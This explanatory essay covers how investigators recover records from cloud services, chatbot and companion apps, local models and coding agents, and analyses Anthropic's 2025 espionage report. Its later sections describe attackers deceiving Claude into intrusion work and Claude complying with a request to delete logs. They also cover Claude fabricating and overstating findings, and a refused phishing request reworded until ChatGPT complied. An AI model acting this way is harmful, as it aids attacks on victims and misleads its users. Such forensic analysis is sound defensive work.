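James Somers, a writer and programmer, was the first person to publish a way into the log. He wanted to watch how good writers revise their work, and he describes his method in *How I Reverse Engineered Google Docs To Play Back Any Document's Keystrokes* (Somers, 2014). He first spent days trying to read the editor's deliberately obscure code. Then he opened Google's revision menu while monitoring his browser's network traffic, and saw the browser send a request with a starting and an ending revision number. When he widened the range, Google's server returned the document's entire history, which was 39,154 revisions for an article he had begun in 2010.

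Somers released Draftback, a browser extension that replays a document's editing history for anyone with permission to edit the document. Roussev and McCulley built a forensic version, kumodocs. The examiner signed in to the account and chose a document and a range of revisions. The tool then requested the log and converted it into a table with one action per line. It also produced the text as of the last revision in that range, along with any comments, suggestions and images it could recover. It could fully interpret only Docs and Slides. For spreadsheets and forms, it saved the log, which the examiner had to decipher.

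Google's log may be unusually easy for outsiders to reach. McCulley saw signs of similar records in Zoho Writer, Dropbox Paper and Microsoft Word Online. He retrieved Zoho's log, 25 revisions at a time, but found no easy way to get the others.

### Alexa: the cloud account and the devices around it

Amazon's voice assistant Alexa runs on devices such as the Echo smart speaker, but most of its records are on Amazon's servers. When police in Arkansas seized an Echo in a murder investigation and asked Amazon for the device's data, Amazon refused to provide any without a valid and binding legal demand. Chung, Park and Lee (2017), in *Digital Forensic Approaches for Amazon Alexa Ecosystem*, mention this case as part of their motivation for working out what an investigator could collect.

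Amazon had not published a list of the requests that its own Alexa app and website used to fetch a user's records. The researchers therefore ran two Echo Dot speakers for about two months, and used a web proxy to inspect the traffic between Amazon's servers and the app or website. They supplemented this with lists that hobbyists had already compiled. Given a valid username and password, Amazon's servers returned:

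- the account holder's name and email address, and the other accounts in the household;
- each speaker's serial number, registered address and time zone;
- Wi-Fi settings, including passwords in plain text;
- linked Google calendars, installed third-party apps and connected devices such as lamps;
- to-do and shopping lists, alarms, timers and music history;
- past conversations with Alexa, with links to the recordings.

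The conversation records are the most useful for investigating an AI incident. Each one could include the time, the device's serial number, Alexa's transcript of what the user said and a link to the voice recording. If Alexa ordered the wrong item, an investigator could compare the recording with the transcript to find out whether Alexa had transcribed the request incorrectly. The recording might also help identify who spoke, which the serial number can't do in a shared house.

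The phones and computers held much less. On Android, one of the app's databases contained login tokens, which the app deleted when the user signed out, and another contained the to-do and shopping lists, which were also in the iPhone backup. The best local evidence was in the caches of the Android app and the Chrome browser, which sometimes held copies of the records that Amazon's servers had returned. But a cached copy existed only if the user had opened the relevant menu, and newer data could overwrite it at any time. Internet Explorer, Edge and Safari stored nothing useful.

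Chung, Park and Lee combined the two sources because each could make up for a weakness in the other. The cloud account had nearly everything, but an investigator needed the password and had practically no way to recover what the user had deleted. A cache didn't require the password and might preserve a deleted record. Their tool, CIFT, puts records from both sources in one database and arranges the dated ones on a timeline. A chart of the results marks items that were found on a device but might no longer exist in the cloud.

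The study shows which kinds of record an investigator could get, but not how many to expect in a real case. The researchers say their method was hard to evaluate objectively because of a lack of comparable work, and they offer charts of their own test data as evidence that it is useful. They did not examine the memory inside the speakers.

Using the login tokens in place of a password is a complex legal issue that courts have not fully addressed, according to SWGDE's *Best Practices for Digital Evidence Acquisition, Preservation, and Analysis* (2025), guidance from a US forensic working group. Local rules may vary even when the investigator has a search warrant, so SWGDE advises consulting a lawyer before using a token without consent.

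### The cost of undocumented records

A provider can freely change an undocumented interface because it has made no promise to outsiders. In their slides for DFRWS (2016), a digital forensics conference, Roussev and McCulley warned that Google's log "can change at any time". They thought logs were easy to collect but much harder to store in a form someone could still read years later. An examiner can keep an old word processor to open old files, but nobody outside Google can keep an old copy of Google Docs, since part of its code runs on Google's servers.

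A second difficulty is working out what the entries mean. McCulley performed one action at a time and looked at what each added to the log. This worked well for typing, where the inserted text is readable, but the spreadsheet log is mostly unlabelled numbers. When he entered the formula AVERAGE(C4:D9) in cell F5, the log represented the range as −1, 5, −3 and −1. The first two numbers are row distances from F5, and the last two are column distances. In each pair, the second number marks the row or column just past the end of the range. An examiner who missed this would read the formula as AVERAGE(C4:E10), and might accuse someone of including figures that they had left out.

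An examiner can guard against such mistakes by repeating the test on a new document in the current version of the service and checking that the log is as expected. A match supports the examiner's interpretation of the entries tested, but it can't establish that the log contains every kind of event, and Google has not published a specification to check it against.

Official interfaces can also be awkward, but the provider documents their rules. Google's guide says that users must mark an old version of an ordinary file, such as a PDF, "Keep Forever" before they can download it. This changes a setting in the suspect's account, but the examiner knows about the change beforehand and can record it.

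### What still works

Google's editing log has been stable. In 2017, McCulley sent a request to the same kind of address that Somers had used in 2014, with the same start and end numbers. Draftback's page in Google's extension store, which Somers updated in May 2026, still says the extension can replay existing documents that the user can edit, including those written before the user installed it. This is good evidence that outsiders can still read the log. Somers had predicted this, reasoning that Google stores these small changes to support real-time collaboration and would not redesign the system just to prevent playback.

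The forensic tool, Kumodocs, requires Python 2.7, which its maintainers stopped supporting in 2020. Most people who use the method today seem to be teachers checking whether students wrote their own essays. Draftback is advertised as having more than 500,000 users, and a similar extension, Revision History, as helping more than 200,000 teachers.

These extensions are convenient for viewing a document's history but less suited to preserving it as evidence. Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, needed a record of every change that about 300 people made to research abstracts. The version histories in Google Docs and Word were too coarse. The Revision History extension had the character-level detail they wanted, but they could not export that data, and Google prohibits automated scraping of its data, so they built their own editor.

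Some newer tools also record the writing process directly instead of relying on Google's log. *Who Asked for This?* (2026) describes Grammarly Authorship, which distinguishes typed, pasted and AI-assisted text in the applications it supports and can replay the session. McCulley found that pasted text appeared in the Slides log as a single entry, which can show that a paragraph was inserted all at once but not whether it came from a chatbot or the writer's own notes. A tool like Authorship may be able to identify the source, but only if someone turned it on before the writing began.

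The Alexa requests are riskier to rely on in an investigation because Chung, Park and Lee last verified them on 29 January 2017, using app and browser versions that are now almost ten years old. An examiner would have to retest each request before using it.

SWGDE suggests more dependable routes in its guidance. When investigators need to compel disclosure, it generally prefers that they serve the provider with a legal demand. When they have consent, or both credentials and legal authority, it recommends using the provider's export tool if there is one. It cautions that an export may be less complete than the provider's response to a legal demand.

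## Chatbots, local models and coding agents: what a seized device shows

A hosted chatbot is a cloud service, like Google Docs or Alexa, so a phone or laptop holds only what the app has copied to it. When people run a model on their own computer, there is no provider, and the device holds the only records. A coding agent's model usually runs on a provider's servers, but its commands run on the user's machine, which may therefore hold evidence that the provider never received.

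### Chatbot apps on phones and computers

Dakota State University's *Forensic Analysis of ChatGPT for Mobile Devices* describes a 2023 test, done soon after OpenAI released its first iPhone app. An examiner used one ChatGPT account to create one conversation to keep, one to delete, and one on a different iPhone. The examiner then opened the app on an iPhone 8 and extracted the phone's files. The app's folder contained the full text of the kept conversation and the one from the other iPhone, but no trace of the deleted one.

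The extraction did not copy the phone's whole file system, so the examiner may have missed remains of the deleted conversation. The app had automatically downloaded the other iPhone's conversation to the iPhone 8, and an investigator who found it there could easily assume that someone had typed it on that phone. An investigator would need other evidence, such as the provider's login records, to find out which device sent a message.

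Browsers kept much less. After the examiner used ChatGPT in Safari on the iPhone and in Chrome on an Android phone, both browsers had evidence of visits to the site, but neither had the conversations.

Tyagi, Gong and Karabiyik later compared the ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini phone apps. ChatGPT and Copilot stored conversations on the phone in plain text, while Gemini kept them entirely in Google's cloud, according to *Forensic and Privacy Analysis of LLM Mobile Apps*, a 2025 summary from the International Forensic Scientist Awards. An examiner would have to get Gemini conversations from the account, for example with Google's export tool, Takeout.

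A computer's memory is another possible source of evidence. In *Digital Forensic Investigation of the ChatGPT Windows Application*, Wanniarachchi Kankanamge, McKenna and colleagues (2025) played a suspect who asked ChatGPT for a phishing email from an invented bank. ChatGPT refused, so they asked for the same email as a "regular" one and got it. They also had it change the name on a picture of a credit card and the salary in an employee's record. They copied the computer's disk and memory and recorded its network traffic, then uninstalled the app and examined the computer again.

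On the disk, the researchers found log files, a timeline and, according to the paper, prompt history. Traces of the app in the Windows registry, a database of settings, remained after the app was removed and after the computer was shut down. Network traffic showed that the computer had contacted ChatGPT's servers, but the researchers could record that traffic only while someone was using the app. They found text from the bank email in the computer's memory both before and after they removed the app, as long as nobody had restarted the computer.

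This finding is weaker than the paper's claim that chat history is recoverable "even after deletion", because removing the app is different from deleting a conversation, and the researchers don't report how much of each conversation they recovered. They also list the computer's memory as 64 GB but each capture as 16 GB, so either a figure is wrong or the captures were incomplete. Still, the result is a good reason to copy a running computer's memory before switching it off. Alnaqbi, Alblooshi and colleagues (2025), in *Forensic Investigations in the Age of AI*, also recovered ChatGPT session tokens and interaction histories, using a Windows computer and an Android phone.

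### Six companion apps

The most detailed evidence on deletion comes from companion apps, which simulate a friend or partner. In *Ex Machina*, Comeaux, Spinosa and colleagues (2026) installed six of these apps on a virtual Google Pixel 8 whose storage they could access without restriction. They chatted with each app, inspected its files and network traffic, and then deleted messages, conversations or whole accounts, depending on what the app allowed.

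| App | Where the researchers got the chats | What they found after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Replika | Phone | Complete conversations in crash logs, even after they deleted the account |
| Linky AI | Phone | The original conversation, still in the database |
| Persona AI and Fantasy AI | Phone | Deleted conversations in the database's write-ahead log, a file of recent changes |
| Kindroid | Server | Nothing they could retrieve after they deleted the account |
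| Character.AI | Server | No deleted messages in the server's responses |

The button for clearing a conversation in Linky AI only started a new one under another number. All four apps that stored chats on the phone left deleted text behind, unlike ChatGPT's iPhone app in 2023.

For Kindroid and Character.AI, the researchers took login tokens from the phone and used them to request the conversations from the server. As in the Alexa study, the phone was useful even though it did not hold the main chat records. Once the conversations were deleted, these requests returned nothing, but this does not prove that the companies had erased the data. Comeaux and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check Character.AI's backups or logs.

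The phone also held data that wasn't visible in the conversation. Replika's database included some of what the paper calls the bot's internal thoughts and a list of facts the app had gathered about the user. Kindroid stored its character's backstory and instructions about communication style in encrypted files. The researchers could decrypt the files because the password was the user's ID, which was also on the phone.

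To test their extraction tool, Comeaux and colleagues asked six apps whether they should rob a convenience store, and later reported that the robbery had gone well. The tool retrieved the conversations from all six. The test was easy because it used few messages and a virtual phone that was already unlocked. The messages were perfectly preserved, but the robbery they described never happened. A chat record can be complete enough to establish what someone typed, but an investigator would still need evidence from the store to show that a robbery took place.

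### Device, export and provider: three copies of one conversation

An investigator may be able to get the same conversation from the device, from an export requested through the user's account, and from the provider. Wanniarachchi Kankanamge and colleagues examined a ChatGPT export that included versions in HTML and in JSON, a structured text format for software. Together, the files held prompts, account details, timestamps and information about shared files.

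The table compares what the studies found on devices and in the export with what a hosted chatbot's provider handles. "Not reported" means the studies give no result for that item.

| Record | Device | User's export | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted chats | Depends on the app | Not reported | Until the provider erases them |
| Edited prompts and regenerated replies | Not reported | Not reported | Processes every version |
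| Uploaded files | The original, if the user still has it | Some information about shared files | Receives the contents |
| Model version | In Safari's history in 2023, as part of the web address | Not reported | Selects the model that runs |
| Hidden instructions | Some, in Kindroid | Not reported | Adds them to the conversation |
| Reasoning | Some, in Replika | Not reported | Generates the full text |
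| Safety flags | Not reported | Not reported | Generates any that exist |

The provider's column lists what its systems must handle to run the service, but the provider may not store all of it. The studies do not establish whether providers save replaced replies or safety flags with a conversation. How long providers keep any of these records depends on the service and the contract.

The gap for edited prompts could change what a conversation appears to mean. In the phishing test, the refused request revealed what the supposed suspect wanted. If the suspect had edited that request instead of sending a second message, a copy containing only the final version would show someone asking for an ordinary bank email. An examiner who can't get the provider's record should at least test how the current app and export handle edited messages before concluding that the request was innocent.

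The user can also delete conversations before requesting an export or change the file before handing it over, so an investigator with legal authority should request the export directly from the provider.

Some users reach a hosted model through another program on their computer, using an API key (a password-like code that identifies the customer's account). *LangurTrace* (Jeong, Lee and Park, 2025) explains that such programs usually store the conversation locally and send it again with every request. The conversation does not appear in the user's history on the chatbot's website, even when the key and the login belong to the same person. The paper concludes that searching the cloud account is generally ineffective in these cases.

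That conclusion holds for an investigator who signs in as the user, but the provider may still have copies of the requests. Anthropic's *Data usage*, a documentation page for its coding agent, gives a standard retention period of 30 days for API customers. A legal demand to the provider could therefore recover requests that a search of the account did not find.

### Models that run on the user's machine

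Anyone with a reasonably powerful computer can download a model and use it offline. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (Murtuza, 2026) examines three tools for doing this. LM Studio is a desktop app with a chat window. Ollama runs a model in the background and accepts prompts from a command line or from other programs. Both use the third tool, llama.cpp, an engine that people can also run directly from the command line.

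Murtuza tested them on Windows and Linux virtual machines, entering ten prompts into each tool, shutting the machine down and searching its disk.

LM Studio kept all ten prompts and replies, with their times, the model's name and the settings. Ollama kept every prompt typed at its command line but no replies, and its history file did not include prompts from other programs. When a user included a prompt in the command that started llama.cpp, it remained in the computer's command history. Prompts typed into an interactive llama.cpp session were not on the disk, so an examiner would have to find them in the computer's memory.

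Murtuza gives Ollama's history file the highest score for forensic value. Jeong and colleagues consider it of limited use because most people reach Ollama through another program's chat window. Their view seems more realistic, since Murtuza found in testing that the file omits prompts entered that way.

Examiners also have to check which version a list of file locations applies to. Murtuza gives the LM Studio version as 0.3.24 but lists installer files for 0.2.22. This may be a clerical error, but the discrepancy matters because version 0.3.16 changed how LM Studio arranges its model files.

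A device that ran a local model can hold some evidence that only the provider would have for a hosted model. Ollama stores a cryptographic hash of each part of a model, which can identify the exact version. LM Studio saves copies of files added to a chat and the user's settings, including custom system prompts. An examiner may therefore be able to rerun the same model with the same instructions and change one input, without needing permission to access the model.

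LM Studio's chat history may differ from what the model received, because the software inserts the user's message into a template before passing it to the model. According to Murtuza, the resulting text appears in a live stream that LM Studio does not save unless the user redirects it to a file. LM Studio also keeps a separate history of requests from scripts and other programs, which do not appear in its chat window.

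Jeong and colleagues measured what survives when a user deletes things. They tested Ollama, LM Studio and three similar apps, Msty, Jan and GPT4All. They also tested Chatbox, a chat window that connects to models running elsewhere. On a Windows machine, they downloaded models, held conversations and uploaded files, then deleted half of each through the app's own menus. Their tool, also called LangurTrace, parsed everything they had not deleted. It recovered the following numbers of deleted items:

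| App | Model downloads | Conversations | Uploaded files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | 5 of 5 | – | – |
| Chatbox | – | 29 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| LM Studio | 5 of 5 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Msty | 5 of 5 | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Jan | 5 of 5 | 50 of 50 | – |
| GPT4All | 0 of 5 | 0 of 50 | – |

A dash means the researchers reported no result. For model downloads, "recovered" means a record of the download remained, often with enough detail to obtain the same model again.

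The differences came mostly from side effects of each app's design. Jan's logs were so detailed that they contained whole conversations and the user's API keys. Chatbox occasionally backed up its main file, so a deleted conversation survived if a backup had included it. Msty removed the message that accompanied an uploaded file but left the file in its folder. An update to any of these apps could change the numbers, as the update to Box's Android app did in the cloud-drive tests.

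Despite the zeros, the conversations may still have been recoverable. The researchers looked only for what their tool could find in the files still on the disk, and did not search the computer's memory or Windows' automatic backups. Murtuza expects deleted LM Studio chats to be highly recoverable from unallocated space, the parts of a disk that Windows has marked as free but not yet overwritten. A test on the same 50 conversations would show how often this works.

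When a user runs a local model, no provider has a copy of the conversation. If an examiner can't recover a deleted conversation from the device, the only other possible source is someone the user sent the text to. A user can also run a model from a USB stick, keep its files on an encrypted drive or switch off Ollama's logs. Murtuza suggests that choosing llama.cpp over LM Studio may indicate that a suspect knew about forensic countermeasures. This is weak evidence, because many people use llama.cpp for its speed and modest hardware requirements.

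Phones can run local models too. Xu, Oygenblik and colleagues report in *Recovering and Rehosting Mobile Local LLM Conversations and Contexts via Memory Forensics* that deleting a conversation also clears its logs from the app's storage, so they turned to the phone's memory.

### Coding agents and the records they leave

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can read and edit files and run commands on a developer's own computer. As it works, it saves a transcript of each session in a folder called `.claude`.

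According to Anthropic's *claude directory*, a guide to this folder, transcripts record anything that passes through a tool, including file contents, command output and pasted text. The transcript can also contain the system prompt, tool definitions and any instruction files that Claude Code loaded. The clerk's device in the joinery payment case held no hidden instructions, but an examiner may find them next to the conversation on a developer's laptop.

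Incident responders have begun to catalogue these files. Intrinsec's *AI Agents X Digital Forensics 03* lists useful fields in a Claude Code transcript, including the time, the agent's working folder, the model that replied and each tool call. Every agent response also includes the identifier of the message it answered.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, stores its records in a similar way. According to Intrinsec's *AI Agents X Digital Forensics 02*, one file lists only the user's prompts, while dated session files also include the agent's replies. The session files also record how many tokens the model used for reasoning, so an examiner can estimate how much reasoning preceded a reply, even though OpenAI withholds the raw reasoning text. *AgentDFIR*, an open-source tool, collects session files from Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and other agents.

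The provider also receives the tool results, but these may poorly describe what happened on the machine. Suppose the joinery firm's clerk asks a coding agent to tidy a folder of invoices, and the agent runs a command that deletes everything from October. Many deletion commands print nothing when they succeed, so the provider's record would contain the command and an empty result. The laptop has the folder, and perhaps a backup or recoverable remains of the missing files.

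Claude Code also saves snapshots of files in its own folder. Pearce's *Anatomy of a Claude Code session* explains that these snapshots allow the rewind command to undo changes to files on the disk as well as messages in the conversation. An examiner could use a snapshot to compare a file before and after the agent edited it. Anthropic's routine telemetry can't be used for this comparison because it excludes code and file paths.

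The laptop may sometimes also have the only copy of the conversation. Some business customers have a contract term called zero data retention, under which Anthropic does not store inputs and outputs after processing them, but Claude Code still writes its local transcript by default. Anthropic may also ask users for permission to upload the raw session file from their disk to help improve the product, which suggests that it does not routinely receive that file.

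If a developer uses Claude Code on the web, the records are in a different place. Those sessions run on virtual machines that Anthropic manages, with a copy of the developer's code. The laptop has little more than a browser's view of the work, and Anthropic runs both the model and the machine where the commands took effect.

### Reading a session file

A session file records work that doesn't appear in the finished product. Programmers usually save completed changes in Git, a system that keeps a history of a project's code. *Between the Commits* (2026) used Claude Code transcripts to look for mistakes that the agent had made and fixed before saving anything to Git. Git's history leaves out such mistakes, much as Google's major revisions leave out edits that its full editing log contains.

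The study also found two ways examiners could misread the file. One is that when a long session fills the model's context, Claude Code compacts the session and writes earlier events to the file again, so an examiner who simply counts events could mistake one command for several. Each event has a unique identifier, which the study used to remove the duplicates.

The agent also sometimes broke working code on purpose to confirm that a test would detect the fault, and then restored the code. An investigator who saw only the damaging edit could mistake it for sabotage or a serious error. The surrounding entries would show the test and the repair.

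Some personal assistant agents also keep local session files. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems from the Forensic Analysis of OpenClaw*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) studied OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that takes instructions through apps such as WhatsApp and can send emails, control a browser and run commands. They applied the before-and-after method of the Dropbox studies on a Linux virtual machine. They also read OpenClaw's source code, which wasn't possible in the Dropbox studies because Dropbox's code was not public.

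Most of the evidence was in one hidden folder. The session transcripts were the richest source, with messages, tool calls and reasoning traces. Other files held the assistant's memory, old copies of its settings and a list of scheduled tasks. If an agent sends a damaging email at 3 a.m., the schedule could show that the user had set up the task days earlier and was not at the keyboard. Temporary logs sat outside the hidden folder, so an examiner who copied only that folder would miss them.

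Gruber and Hilgert warn that the same request may not produce the same traces twice, because which tools the model calls depends on the context and the state of the machine. This limits what examiners can infer from laboratory tests. A test on Dropbox could show that uploading a file normally adds a certain database row, so a missing row was evidence that no upload took place. With an agent, a test can show where the records are and what their fields mean, but one missing trace is much weaker evidence that the user never made the request.

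The user's part in the events can also be unclear. *Lab Notes* (2026) points out that people often give Claude Code broad permission at the start of a session and may not review each action. The transcript can establish that the agent ran a command under someone's account, but this doesn't show that the person knew about the command. Any record of the person specifically approving it would be relevant.

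### How easily a user can change or delete it

Claude Code's transcripts are unencrypted text files, and according to Anthropic's guide, only the operating system's file permissions protect them. Anyone who can use the developer's account can open a transcript in a text editor and change a prompt, a command or a result. An agent that runs commands with the same permissions can, in principle, also change them. A file like this belongs at the bottom of the scale that Nian and colleagues use to grade logs.

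An examiner can check such a file against other evidence, so *Cryptographic Forensics for AI Coding Agent Sessions*, a developer's blog post, goes too far when it argues that the file proves nothing to an outsider who does not trust the machine. A careless edit might leave a reply linked to a message that no longer exists. Someone might change one copy of an event and overlook the duplicate that Claude Code wrote during compaction, so an examiner should compare duplicates before discarding them. The separate prompt history may still contain the original request, and the files on the disk may not match the altered transcript. However, a careful user could fix all of these, so a consistent transcript does not prove that nobody has tampered with it.

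Deleting a transcript takes even less skill, because Claude Code removes most of them after 30 days by default. If the joinery firm noticed the missing October invoices six weeks later, the transcript would probably be gone without anyone having tried to hide it. Willison (2025), who had accumulated 379 MB of session files, complained about this default and recommended a setting that delays deletion for 274 years. Recent versions keep transcripts from Claude's desktop app and Cowork indefinitely unless the user or employer sets a limit.

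A user can also shorten the period to one day, turn off transcripts altogether, or run a purge command that deletes a project's transcripts, file snapshots and matching prompts. The purge does not delete the session's temporary files, which stay in a separate folder until the user or the operating system clears them. Any copy of Claude Code's memory saved for troubleshooting contains the full conversation, and neither the purge nor the automatic clean-up removes it.

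An examiner should copy Claude Code's session folder before opening the program on a seized computer. Claude Code automatically deletes old sessions during normal use, so opening it to read one session could delete others.

The best way to check a suspicious transcript is to compare it with the provider's copy, if one still exists. If the laptop's file shows that a command returned "permission denied" but the provider received "42 files deleted", either one of the records was changed or the software altered the result before sending it. Under its standard commercial terms, Anthropic keeps its copy for 30 days, so an investigator who spends a month examining the laptop first may have nothing left to compare it with.

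## Anthropic's 2025 espionage case: an investigation from the provider's records

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an investigation that began with the provider's records instead of a seized device. Spies had used Claude Code to attack organisations in several countries. Anthropic says it could see only their use of Claude, so the case gives a good idea of how much an investigator can learn from a provider's records alone.

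Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. It spent the next ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organisations where it thought appropriate. The group had targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions. It estimated that Claude had done 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. According to Anthropic's shorter web summary, people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

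Anthropic's only explanation of how it noticed the group is that the "sustained nature" of the attack eventually triggered detection. This suggests that the detection system monitored activity over time, since each task looked legitimate in isolation. Anthropic doesn't say what the system measured. It also doesn't say when the group started, so readers can't work out how long the campaign went unnoticed.

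Anthropic also doesn't explain how it linked the accounts. A provider could compare payment details, IP addresses, login times or unusual phrases that recur in the prompts. A shared payment card is much better evidence that two accounts belong together than a shared IP address, which may only mean that both use the same VPN, a service that hides its customers' own addresses. Wrongly adding an account to the group would also add that account's targets to the 30.

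### The findings and the records behind them

The table sets out Anthropic's main answer to each of the five questions, a record that could support it, and what the company published.

| Question | Anthropic's finding | Provider record that could support it | What the report contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who used the system? | A Chinese state-sponsored group | Account details, IP addresses, times of use | The conclusion |
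| What did the model receive? | False claims that the work was defensive testing | Prompts | A paraphrase |
| What did it produce and do? | 80–90% of the tactical work | Tool calls and their times | Rough totals and two example timelines |
| What effect did that have outside? | A handful of successful intrusions | Tool results sent back to Claude | The conclusion, with no victims named |
| Why did it happen? | The attackers deceived Claude and hid the larger plan | Prompts, reasoning and any safety flags | An explanation |

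The attribution to China depends heavily on evidence from outside Anthropic. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers. Anthropic's records could supply the data on this group, such as the addresses it connected from, but the data on the earlier hackers has to come from records of their attacks.

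The usage logs also showed that the group mostly worked from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m., took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. This is weaker evidence, because Singapore and Taiwan share China's time zone and an attacker who wanted to look Chinese could keep the same hours. Klein said he couldn't disclose everything behind the attribution, so outsiders can't judge whether Anthropic's "high confidence" is justified.

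Even if a provider links the right account to an attack, the account may not belong to the attacker. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a later threat report, describes criminals who stole a company's API keys for AI services. For about three weeks, they used one of those keys, and therefore the company's account, to attack other organisations.

Anthropic had the prompts, the ideal record for answering the second question, but it only paraphrased them. According to the full report on the espionage case, the human operators claimed to work for cybersecurity firms. According to the web summary, they told Claude that it worked for one. Both could be true of different sessions, and the main finding doesn't depend on this detail, but quoting a few lines of the prompts would have resolved the discrepancy.

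The attackers' own software divided the operation into small tasks, tracked its progress and combined the results of many sessions. Anthropic received the tasks, but not necessarily the software or the plan it followed. The company's investigators would have had to reconstruct the campaign from sessions that each contained only a small part of it, which is another reason the links between accounts matter.

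### What the 80–90% measures

Anthropic doesn't say what the 80–90% is a percentage of. It cites the operation's tempo, request volume and activity patterns as confirmation, and gives two example timelines. In one, Claude works for one to four hours and a person for 2 to 10 minutes. In the other, Claude works for two to six hours and a person for 5 to 20 minutes. The human share of the time in these examples is about 1–14%, whereas Anthropic estimates the human share of "total effort" at 10–20%. Effort presumably includes something besides time, perhaps the importance of the decisions, which no log measures directly.

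The figure also covers only tactical work. Klein told CyberScoop that the hardest part of the operation was building the software that directed Claude, and that people had to do this. Anthropic would have little record of that work unless the builders had used Claude for it. Klein also thought the campaign would have taken a team of about ten people without Claude, but outsiders could not derive this expert estimate from the logs alone.

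At its peak the group sent thousands of requests, often several per second. That speed rules out a person typing each request, but an ordinary script can match it, so it doesn't prove that Claude was working autonomously, although Anthropic treats it as proof. To find out how much Claude decided for itself, an investigator would need to compare each task with the tool calls that followed and see how much the task had already specified.

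The web summary first gave the speed as thousands of requests per second, and Anthropic corrected this to a lower rate the next day. The full report had the lower rate, but a reader who noticed the difference had no log to check it against.

### Claude's results and the victims' logs

According to Anthropic, Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally fabricated data. It reported login details that didn't work and presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. The attackers therefore had to check its results, and investigators have to check them too.

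Suppose Claude ends a session by reporting that it logged in to a company's database and copied 10,000 records. The transcript is good evidence that Claude generated this message, but the message alone doesn't establish that anyone copied anything. If an earlier tool result contains the records, the claim is much more credible, because the result came from software outside the model. But the attackers' own tools returned that result, and the database might have been a decoy the company set up to study intruders. The company's logs could show whether an outsider logged in, which system they reached and how much data left it.

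Claude also kept files on the operation's progress, including the login details it had collected, so that the attackers could resume after a break. A password that Claude made up in one session could reappear in a later one, like the false account number in the joinery agent's memory, and might then seem to have come from the victim's system.

Anthropic distinguished the roughly 30 targets from the few intrusions it validated, but didn't explain how it validated them. Some of the organisations it notified may have confirmed an intrusion from their own logs, though its report mentions no such confirmation. The opening of CyberScoop's article loses the distinction between targets and intrusions, describing a group that used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations.

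Anthropic's records could also miss damage. The company reports evidence that the group passed its access to other teams after the first intrusions. If those teams didn't use Claude, whatever they did next would appear only in the victims' logs or the teams' own.

The fifth question is why Claude cooperated and why the group chose it. Anthropic attributes Claude's cooperation to the attackers lying about their purpose and giving Claude tasks too small to reveal the plan. Anthropic could have tested this explanation by re-running the requests without the cover story, but it describes no such test.

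The group's choice of Claude is harder to explain from a provider's records. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that it would have made more sense for a Chinese state group to build something in-house, where no American company was watching. She suggested that the hackers wanted Washington to notice them, which is possible, but nothing Anthropic published is evidence for it.

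### The criticism, and Anthropic's reply

The report met immediate scepticism. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) described how some security researchers and AI practitioners called the report "made up" and others accused the company of overstating the incident. In The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, a consultant complained that defenders had received no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as IP addresses, domain names and file hashes that an organisation can search for in its own logs. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, made the same complaint and added that existing tools could detect the techniques in the report.

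Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but asked for evidence in the form of prompts, code samples and failures. She pointed out that nobody outside the company knew how often people had intervened or how reliable Claude's outputs had been.

Klein replied that Anthropic had given indicators to technology firms, research labs and others it had information-sharing agreements with, but had not wanted to release them publicly. This partly answers Beaumont, since the recipients could search their own systems, although a small company outside those agreements could not. It doesn't answer Easterly, because a list of IP addresses might help a victim find an intrusion but would not help anyone check that Claude had done 80–90% of the work. Outsiders would need a sample of the sessions to check that,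 perhaps with the victims' names and the dangerous details removed. The missing evidence is no reason to think that Anthropic invented the case, but without it readers have to trust Anthropic's figures.

Anthropic has since published more in a September 2026 report, which covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. For one suspected Russian espionage group, the report includes the malware's name, an operator's online handle, a count of more than 20 targeted organisations and a section for indicators of compromise. It also refers to a July 2026 Microsoft report that describes the same method of theft and malware delivery, so readers can compare accounts from two companies that hold different records.

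The later report also marks some outside effects as unconfirmed. For example, it says that criminals who had broken into an energy company "claimed" they could remotely control the chargers in customers' homes. But it describes the Russian group's use of Claude in prose, and outsiders still can't measure how much of the work Claude did.

### Mexico: outsiders find the conversations

Attackers sometimes expose their own copies of the records. In early 2026 Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, reported on a breach of Mexican government agencies after finding the attacker's conversations with Claude. According to Claims Journal (2026), Gambit's researchers found the conversations publicly available online while looking for evidence of recent attacks. The attack began in December 2025. Gambit reported the theft of 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records.

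The conversations gave outsiders the kind of evidence about inputs and outputs that Easterly had wanted in the espionage case. The attacker claimed to be pursuing a bug bounty, a reward for reporting security flaws, and told Claude to delete logs. In a transcript provided by Gambit, Claude objected: "In legitimate bug bounty, you don't need to hide your actions." The attacker then changed approach, and Claude complied.

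Gambit also had evidence of how the attacker used two providers' models together, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI would each see only how their own models were used. OpenAI said that it had identified the hacker's attempts to violate its policies and that its tools had refused to comply. But Gambit said that ChatGPT had advised the attacker on moving through the victims' networks. Perhaps OpenAI was referring only to the attempts it had identified. Without the recovered material, outsiders would have had little reason to question OpenAI's statement.

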